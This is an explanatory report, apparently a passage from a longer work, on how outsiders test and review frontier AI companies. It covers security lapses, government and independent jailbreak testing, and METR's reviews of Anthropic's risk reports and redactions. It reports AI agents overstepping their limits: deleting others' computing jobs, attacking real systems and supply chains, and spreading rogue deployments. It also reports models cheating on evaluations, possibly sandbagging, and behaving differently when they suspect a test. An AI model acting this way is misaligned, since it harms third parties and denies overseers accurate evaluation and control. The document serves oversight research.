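The disclosed incidents mostly involved ordinary mistakes and suppliers. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an intruder had taken the names and email addresses of some of its API customers from Mixpanel, its web analytics supplier. In late March 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files that anyone could open through public web addresses, including a draft announcement of a new model. Neither incident exposed weights, but the second shows that a company with an ISO 27001 certificate can still leave unpublished files publicly accessible.

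In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models. One was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. The contractors had access to it for about two weeks. According to the security blogger's commentary, Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody had reached the weights or customer data. The fast response counts in Anthropic's favour, but the company took about two weeks to learn of the access. Using a model through a stolen key is much less serious than having its weights, because the company can cancel the key.

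Anthropic found a much longer failure in the same part of its business. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human-feedback platforms. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access through those platforms. The failure began the month Anthropic announced ASL-3 and lasted eleven months. It was a failure of safeguards, and no model weights were taken.

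The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so an auditor who sampled that record would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic later checked the conversations it had kept. Excluding authorised testing, the check flagged 62 conversations, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three incidents to a misconfigured test environment run by a third party. Claude models, running without their cyber safeguards for an evaluation, reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Here too, a supplier's setup broke a separation that everyone assumed was in place, and an audit of Anthropic's own offices might never cover that setup.

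The August risk report also describes a failure inside Anthropic that the security blogger singles out. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and Anthropic's monitoring covered neither the employee nor the agents. One of the agents deleted a large number of other people's computing jobs, and Anthropic learned about the agents only because those jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, though its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive computers.

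## Tests by government institutes and by outsiders with public access

Outsiders can check how a model behaves more directly than how well a company guards its weights, because they can send the model requests and read its responses. How much they learn depends on what the company gives them. Two government bodies test models before public release: Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States Department of Commerce. Many other researchers have to wait for the release and use the public version.

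### Access by agreement

Both institutes rely on voluntary agreements with the companies. CAISI signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, having renegotiated its earlier partnerships. The agreements cover tests before and after release, including tests in classified settings, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a notice from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. Experts from other parts of the government may take part. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

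Developers frequently give CAISI models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Testers want these versions because when a model refuses a request, such as one for help breaking into a server, they can't tell whether it could have helped. Tests without safeguards show what a thief with the weights could get out of the model. Testers keep the safeguards on to measure how hard it would be for an ordinary user to get the same help. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies must run both kinds of test and report both results.

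The time evaluators get for testing varies widely. OpenAI worked with AISI for months in 2025, but NIST's notice mentions no minimum period for CAISI's tests, and private evaluators often have to hurry. OpenAI and SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed that SecureBio would have five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. NPR reported that SecureBio got four and narrowed its assessment. Under AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

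Testers give the company the details of what they find, but the public usually receives much less. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported in January 2026 that AISI had published detailed evaluations of only two models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had released results for 22 others without naming them, based on 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards. The results showed that every model was vulnerable, but readers could not tell which company's claims to doubt. AISI has since published findings on several named models, though no one is required to act on them.

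The American government has been even less open about its criteria. The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the start date. It still hadn't released the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Until it does, outsiders can't tell what a model has achieved by meeting the framework.

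Voluntary access can also end with little warning. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first, although American bodies had tested it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* described this as the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them.

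In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was again testing the latest models. They included Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* called the change a win for the British government. When a reporter asked whether it would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

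### Two sets of repairs in 2025

The clearest public examples of government testing that improved a product come from OpenAI. One involves ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI got early access to learn how the system was built and later attacked the released version. Its team found two previously unknown weaknesses that at first seemed useless because other protections blocked them. When the team combined the weaknesses with a way of hijacking the AI agent itself, the attack worked about half the time.

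CAISI's working attack could have let someone control the computer OpenAI's agent was working on and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The attack proved that the protections could fail, but the evidence for the repair is weaker because OpenAI's account doesn't mention CAISI attacking the repaired version.

From May 2025, AISI repeatedly attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, looking for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and models with some guardrails removed. The testers could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and could have individual protections switched off. The two teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. After each round of attacks,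 OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and AISI attacked them again.

AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI then retrained some of its filters and corrected product settings that had let harmful material through without moderation. According to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal jailbreak then took sophisticated methods and triggered many warnings, so OpenAI expected its monitoring to catch and ban a real attacker who tried to develop one. That seems reasonable, but it assumes that staff act on the warnings and that the attacker doesn't spread the work over many accounts. AISI's attacks didn't test the bans, because OpenAI had switched them off for the testers.

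These improvements match a wider pattern. AISI found that, for certain kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model as to break another released six months earlier. It still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

AISI's results can also qualify a company's claim without leading to a known fix. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a new test based on a July incident in which its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. The test measured how often a model given a difficult or impossible task went beyond the target it was authorised to attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and OpenAI reported 0 per cent for Astra.

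On 28 September AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through software or services that the victim relies on. The Next Web reported that, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, Astra carried out such attacks in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent. In OpenAI's own test, however, Astra looked much safer than its predecessor.

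Both results can be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. On 9 September, OpenAI had added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". AISI then found a setting where Astra failed. AISI's percentages show that readers shouldn't treat OpenAI's 0 per cent as a general property of Astra. They don't predict how often ordinary customers will see such failures, because they come from simulations of a model without its usual filters.

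AISI ran its own evaluation instead of checking OpenAI's. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, distinguishes these two approaches in its guidance *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It calls examining a safety claim with the outsider's own methods "robustness", and checking the developer's tests and reasoning "confirmation". To confirm the 0 per cent result, an outsider would have to rerun OpenAI's test with the same prompts and scoring, or examine whether the test measures what OpenAI says it does.

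According to the guidance, rerunning a test often exposes scoring biases or results that change with small differences in wording. But reruns need a nearly identical model and complete documentation, which outsiders often can't get. Reviewing a test's design on paper requires less access but can't catch mistakes made while running the test. A company may also hire outsiders because it lacks expertise or staff, and they may design tests for it without checking any of its claims. The guidance comes from a body made up of developers, and it lets developers choose when to involve outsiders and how deeply.

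Testing with weakened safeguards can be dangerous. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had found models acting beyond the intended boundaries of a cyber evaluation. During a routine AISI test, agents also took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. In October, AISI published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack. An institute that asks for the most dangerous version of a model therefore needs security that matches the danger, and AISI says it is still working on its own security.

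### What the public product can reveal

Researchers who use only the public product don't depend on a company's goodwill. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on how to report flaws in AI systems, argues that these independent testers draw on a larger pool of people and broader expertise, have no conflict of interest, and can react quickly to new problems. They also test the product that customers use. But they can't turn filters off, so when a request fails, they often can't tell whether the model or a filter stopped it. They also can't see the company's logs, and the company can change the product during testing.

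FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, published a test of this kind in July 2026. The test compared the safeguards on four leading models under identical conditions, using harmful requests about hacking and several types of weapon. FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks on each model, all built from publicly documented methods. A computer assembled 1,000 of them at random, and experts guided the other 500. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one subject area.

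FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the first cost less than $300 to find on each model. It found none on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where it estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. All four models faced the same attacks, so the gap between them matters more than any single figure. The gap also shows that one company's careful safeguards do little for public safety if a determined user can take a refused request to a competitor.

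FAR.AI doesn't certify the two stronger models as secure. By the calculation used earlier for Lark-4, 1,500 failures would put the success rate below 0.2 per cent, but only for independent attacks of the same kind. The test left out more complex and expensive attacks that adapt to the model's responses, where an institute with inside access has an advantage. It also didn't measure whether the answers from the two weaker models would have helped a real attacker. FAR.AI showed each company its findings before publication so it could correct errors and improve its safeguards, so some of the weaknesses may have been fixed by the time the comparison came out.

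### Grades based on published documents

Other outsiders grade companies on what the companies have published, without testing the models. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covered nine companies and 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Each of the seven reviewers decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute published the average of their grades but not the individual grades.

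These grades partly reflect disclosure, so if Larkfield and a competitor follow identical safety procedures but only the competitor publishes them, the competitor will get the better grade. A company with an impressive written policy that staff ignore could do better than both. Information sharing is also one of the six areas the index grades, and its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Neither measures whether a safeguard works. The index uses some test results, mainly scores on public safety benchmarks, but these make up a small part of the 37 indicators.

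A company's grade can differ widely from its test results. Google DeepMind came third of the nine companies in the index, with a C, in the same month that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks on its Gemini 3.1 Pro. The index covers many subjects besides resistance to jailbreaks, so this doesn't prove that the grade was wrong. But a customer would have learned little from the grade about how well Gemini's safeguards work.

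The reviewers received companies' answers to the survey, which asked about outside testing before release, internal use of models and protection for whistleblowers, among other things. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, but xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. The answers can fill gaps in the public record, but they are the companies' own statements, and the institute warns about relying on these. It found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their companies' conduct, which made stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

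*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of that spring. Each report contained useful details that the other two lacked about the chemical and biological tests. A ranking of the three companies' testing based on these reports would therefore partly reflect what each company chose to include.

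### Whether companies act on the findings

A test improves safety only if somebody acts on the result. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, looked for public evidence that companies had acted on test results. It drew 1,120 distinct findings from 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026.

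Most of these findings called for no response. The study classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's preset criteria for significant risk. The study then looked for measures that the company had publicly documented and explicitly credited to the outside finding. A measure had to be specific and proportionate, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access.

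The authors found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 per cent. Governments did little more. The authors found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

Companies may have acted on some of the 86 per cent of warnings that the study counted as having no response. If OpenAI had repaired ChatGPT Agent in 2025 without mentioning CAISI, the study would have recorded no response. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 says that the company reproduces, mitigates and retests reported jailbreaks, but such a general statement doesn't meet the study's definition either. Companies have reasons to stay quiet, since disclosing a repair can help attackers or embarrass the company. The study also leaves out unpublished evaluations, which is a serious gap because CAISI alone has completed more than 40 and institutes send much of their detailed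 advice privately.

The 25 documented responses need some caution too, because a company's announcement of a repair doesn't prove that it worked. The study's most secure conclusion is therefore that outsiders usually can't trace a serious finding to a repair using the public record. Casper and his co-authors recommend formal procedures for response, repair, verification and follow-up, modelled on those in sectors such as food, drugs and transport.

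### Why a test result may not carry over to real use

Some results go out of date because a company updates a model without renaming it. After publishing its first results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version of the model. It did better and was the first to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks.

Results also depend on how much computing the testers let a model use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI test in which raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) improved its performance by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the test didn't establish the most the model could do.

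Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had achieved some successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Testers face a harder problem when a model recognises a test, because they can't correct for this by removing a few bad results. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) by giving it questions in a setting where high scores might lead the developer to block its release or erase some of its abilities. GPT-5.5 got nearly everything right, but in 52 per cent of these samples its written reasoning contained clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in a version without the threat. The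 result may therefore reflect how GPT-5.5 behaves when it suspects a test, and is weaker evidence of how it behaves otherwise.

Testers may not be able to rely on such signs for much longer. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 experiment in which the non-profit Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied who the model thought it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed they were talking to an AI company's staff. Older models sometimes mentioned this in their reasoning. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that in newer models it is "no longer visible".

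Researchers disagree about how much these problems undermine testing. NPR reported that Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat in pursuit of long-term goals. The forum essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects that if a company may proceed until a tester proves danger, the public carries the burden of proof. It also quotes AISI's statement that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety. The essay makes a good argument against treating a test that finds no danger as permission to release a model, but any weaknesses that testers find are still real.

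One possible remedy is to observe models in ordinary use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it hasn't detected that it is being audited. Steinhardt objected that random samples of real conversations don't reveal new problems before they happen. Sampling also requires the company's conversation records, which researchers with only public access don't have.

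## Outside reviews of company risk reports and their redactions

An AI company's staff judge how dangerous a model is using conversation records, training details and internal test results that stay inside the company. Anthropic explains this judgement, with evidence, in risk reports. It publishes the reports with some passages removed, and it has let METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, read fuller versions. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. How much the public can learn from these reviews depends on what METR saw and what it was free to write, which both varied between reviews.

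### METR's early work with OpenAI and Anthropic

METR was originally called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center. Under that name it tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked with Anthropic on Claude, and some people called it an auditor. METR objected publicly, writing that it had not "audited" either model and that the work had been informal pilots or research collaborations, which provided no meaningful oversight.

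METR had worked under confidentiality agreements, so it was neither allowed nor required to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally expected its findings to influence a release. Its access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. OpenAI gave METR several early versions of GPT-4, but not the released version, which could handle longer texts. It also didn't let METR fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular purpose). OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that judging the released model reliably would require both access to it and the ability to fine-tune it.

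### The pilot of October 2025

Two years later, Anthropic gave METR much more material to review. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic described the report as practice for obligations its Responsible Scaling Policy might impose in future, so the outside review was voluntary.

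The report covered nine ways in which Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 might do such damage, such as poisoning the training data of future models or copying itself out of the company. Anthropic made three general arguments against all nine: that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while working on them, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. The published evidence included test results, observations of the models in use and information about safeguards.

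METR also saw a good deal of unpublished evidence. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, samples of data from behavioural tests, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 fell below the company's next autonomy threshold. Anthropic answered further questions in writing and in calls, and let METR ask another evaluator, Apollo Research, what it had observed when testing an early version of Opus 4.

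METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was to Anthropic's argument that a model this limited couldn't keep up a deception without working it out in its written reasoning. METR replied that a model might leave a bad goal unmentioned out of something like instinct, especially if training had discouraged it from writing such things down. The model might also learn to recognise a test without reasoning about it. METR thought this unlikely in Opus 4, and the objection only slightly reduced its confidence in the conclusion.

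METR was also unimpressed by one set of experiments that Anthropic cited, in which auditors found a flaw planted in a model. The planted flaw was broad and easy to trigger, so finding it was weak evidence that Anthropic would notice a rare or subtle one.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic revised its report in response to many of them, so the published review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new. The revisions improved the report, but readers can't see most of the problems METR originally found.

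### How a reviewer can check a redaction

A reader of the public version can't tell whether a removed passage contains a trade secret or something embarrassing. A reviewer who has read both versions can describe the passage without revealing it. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from the earlier examples, removes a figure from its risk report, citing commercial secrecy. The reviewer can confirm that the figure is a training cost, that competitors would benefit from knowing it, and that it doesn't affect the report's conclusion. If the removed passage instead reports a failed safety test, the reviewer can say publicly that the stated reason is wrong.

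Anthropic asked METR to judge its redactions by four criteria: scope, justification, balance and materiality. In the pilot report, for example, Anthropic redacted details of how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, including an estimate of the growth in effective compute. Effective compute is the amount of computation that a fixed set of algorithms would need to reach the same performance, so a company that makes its algorithms twice as efficient doubles its effective compute even if it adds no chips.

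| Criterion | Question | METR's answer for the effective-compute estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of material did the company remove? | Technical details of how its models differ across generations, with the cut marked in the text |
| Justification | Does the stated reason hold? | Yes, the material was commercially sensitive and could plausibly help competitors |
| Balance | Is the company's interest in secrecy reasonable when set against the public's interest in knowing? | Yes, but Anthropic should summarise what it had removed |
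| Materiality | Does the removed material affect the reviewer's assessment? | Yes, it supported METR's view of Opus 4's abilities and of whether the report also applied to Opus 4.1 |

Anthropic followed the recommendation and says in its public report that it shared such an estimate with METR. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, which gives readers some assurance that nothing is missing elsewhere. But METR couldn't directly verify the estimate, so readers have to trust both Anthropic's figure and METR's judgement of it.

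In March 2026, METR applied the same criteria to a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers five removed passages. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic had removed the fifth for "public safety reasons", and METR thought the label should also mention operational security. METR supported all five removals on the whole but thought Anthropic could publish some information from one passage with little downside. These corrections are small, but a company has more reason to label its redactions accurately if it expects an outsider to check them.

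A review of redactions covers only what the company put in the unredacted report. Anthropic gave METR other information in private correspondence, and METR didn't review whether the report should have included it. A company could therefore get a favourable review of its redactions after leaving its most awkward evidence out of the report.

Giving a reviewer the full text also creates another copy to protect. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they accessed nothing sensitive.

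### The GPT-5 checklist

Some facts a reviewer needs may not be in any report, redacted or not. METR had this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before release in 2025. It used an AI system to read GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. METR couldn't inspect the model's training, and its conclusion would be much weaker if OpenAI had trained the model to make its reasoning look innocent.

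METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of assumptions for the company to confirm. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers had made it more confident that its results weren't misleading. METR relied on these attestations without inspecting the facts behind them.

METR sent Anthropic a similar checklist for the pilot review and published the questions. It asked Anthropic to confirm, among other things, that:

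- no training had quietly reduced a dangerous ability that the tests were meant to measure;
- no training had directly penalised the model for writing about deception or cheating in its reasoning;
- nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose at any stage of training, and Anthropic had run checks that should have caught it;
- METR had enough access to get results comparable to the best that Anthropic had seen;
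- Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential.

The checklist uncovered one mistake. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of its risk report and later published information about the problem. METR's account doesn't suggest that the first answer was meant to mislead. At a large company, the person who fills in a form may not know what a training team did months earlier, and precise questions give them a reason to check.

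A dishonest company could confirm every line. Some items also cover only what the company knows, so a company that had never looked for a problem could truthfully say it knew of none. METR partly dealt with this by asking whether Anthropic had run checks that should have found deliberate underperformance. It also asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

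METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed one employee, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist. A single interview gives very little protection against deceit, since one person may not know about everything on the list. METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers or reveal which assumptions the company had confirmed, so readers know only that Anthropic completed the checklist.

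### The Opus 4.6 sabotage report

In its pilot report, Anthropic cited Opus 4's unreliability as evidence that the risk of sabotage was low. For Opus 4.6, it put more weight on its alignment assessment, a set of tests and observations meant to show whether the model had dangerous goals, and again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR agreed, but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

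METR didn't accept all of the reasoning. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the assessment, because models can often recognise an artificial scenario and Anthropic hadn't studied in depth how this affected the results. In its own tests, METR also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though the comparison is rough because it hadn't tested the two models in exactly the same way. METR thought that if the assessment had missed minor misbehaviour, it might have missed something worse.

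METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points, and some answers made its opinion more favorable and others less. It had worried that some training tasks might reward the model for seeking power. Anthropic then shared more results from an automated scan of these tasks and described how staff had reviewed them, and METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

Anthropic also privately admitted problems with its experiments on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The published score was probably too high. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's skill at such tasks, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained unnoticed errors.

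METR sent its draft review to Anthropic on 25 February, and Anthropic revised its report within a week. METR then dropped two significant and six minor issues from its review. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic assumed in its central argument that bad goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning (training by reward), although earlier stages of training could plausibly produce them too.

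METR (2026) published its reviews of both the original and the revised report, so readers can see what METR objected to and which objections Anthropic resolved.

### A survey of 16 employees

The next review was more critical. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for the other fields. A model that could do the work of AI researchers might speed up AI development dramatically.

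Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50% chance". If all 16 had thought the chance was 40 per cent, the published result would have been the same.

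The sample was also small. Even if it had been random and all 16 respondents had answered no, up to about 17 per cent of all employees could still have disagreed, by the calculation used earlier for Lark-4. The wording may also have influenced the answers. At the start of the survey, employees read that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

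Five of the 16 employees at first gave a higher estimate. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned in correspondence that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR also thought that a follow-up conversation could make employees feel pressure to give a reassuring answer, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received.

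METR objected to the survey and also to Anthropic's reasoning, which treated the absence of full automation as enough to show that the risk was low. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems carried out all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research.

METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to establish this. Based on that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own evaluations and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field of research.

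METR again wrote two reviews. One covered the report as it stood on 27 April, and the other assumed that Anthropic would correct its account of the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the survey question. METR recommended reading the first review and promised another if the actual changes affected its opinion. By the time both reviews came out on 8 May, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the risk report nor METR's reviews covered.

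This part of the report had no redactions for METR to assess, but it relied heavily on unpublished evidence, such as the survey itself, which readers couldn't check.

### The four-company report of May 2026

In these reviews, METR responded to an argument made by Anthropic. In a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR instead investigated the same question at all four companies and wrote the report itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether the AI agents that these companies use internally might deliberately act against the company's wishes. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

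The companies let METR test internal models and read those models' written reasoning, which users of public products often can't see in full. They also gave METR non-public evidence about how they keep their agents under control. METR then prepared a private report for each company. Each company could choose which of its non-public evidence METR included in the public report, but none had editorial control.

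This arrangement gave METR more freedom than Anthropic's veto had allowed in the March and May reviews. A company couldn't soften a conclusion it disliked, but it could withhold evidence that would have persuaded a sceptical reader. METR addressed this with a general statement that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. This statement mainly covers the fourth criterion, materiality.

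According to a summary by URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), METR's main conclusion was that the agents of early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. This doesn't mean that METR had caught an agent doing so. METR's report came out two months after the assessment period ended, and some of the models and controls may have changed by then.

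### The August 2026 risk report

In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low, as The Next Web noted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also describes changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy's rules on redactions and on the governance and review of risk reports. METR reviewed two sections of the report that autumn.

The first of these reviews was fairly light. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document. They had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced broader access for outside evaluators, and they expected later work to have different terms. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi summarized their review as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk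 was low.

METR had far more evidence for its second review, which covered automated research and was published on 5 November. The review was part of a larger investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI.

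In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set. This disagreement was more serious than those over the February report because it concerned whether Anthropic had correctly applied its own policy. The public could see little of the evidence, since Anthropic had redacted much of what METR found most informative in the wider investigation.

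| METR's review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over METR's text | Effect on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, pilot | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, staff interviews | Check before publication | None |
| March 2026, Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, written answers | Redaction and veto | METR reworded one minor point |
| May 2026, automated research | Supplementary evidence, including the survey questions | Redaction and veto | None |
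| October 2026, misalignment | Internal risk report only | Redaction and veto | Minor changes after feedback, no redactions |
| November 2026, automated research | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Redaction of non-public information | METR described the redactions that mattered to its conclusions |

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what was behind the speedup could help other companies go faster, which would make the risks worse.

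The second reason is plausible, since a method that speeds up Anthropic's research would probably work elsewhere. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and ETV Bharat noted that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed to any particular redaction.

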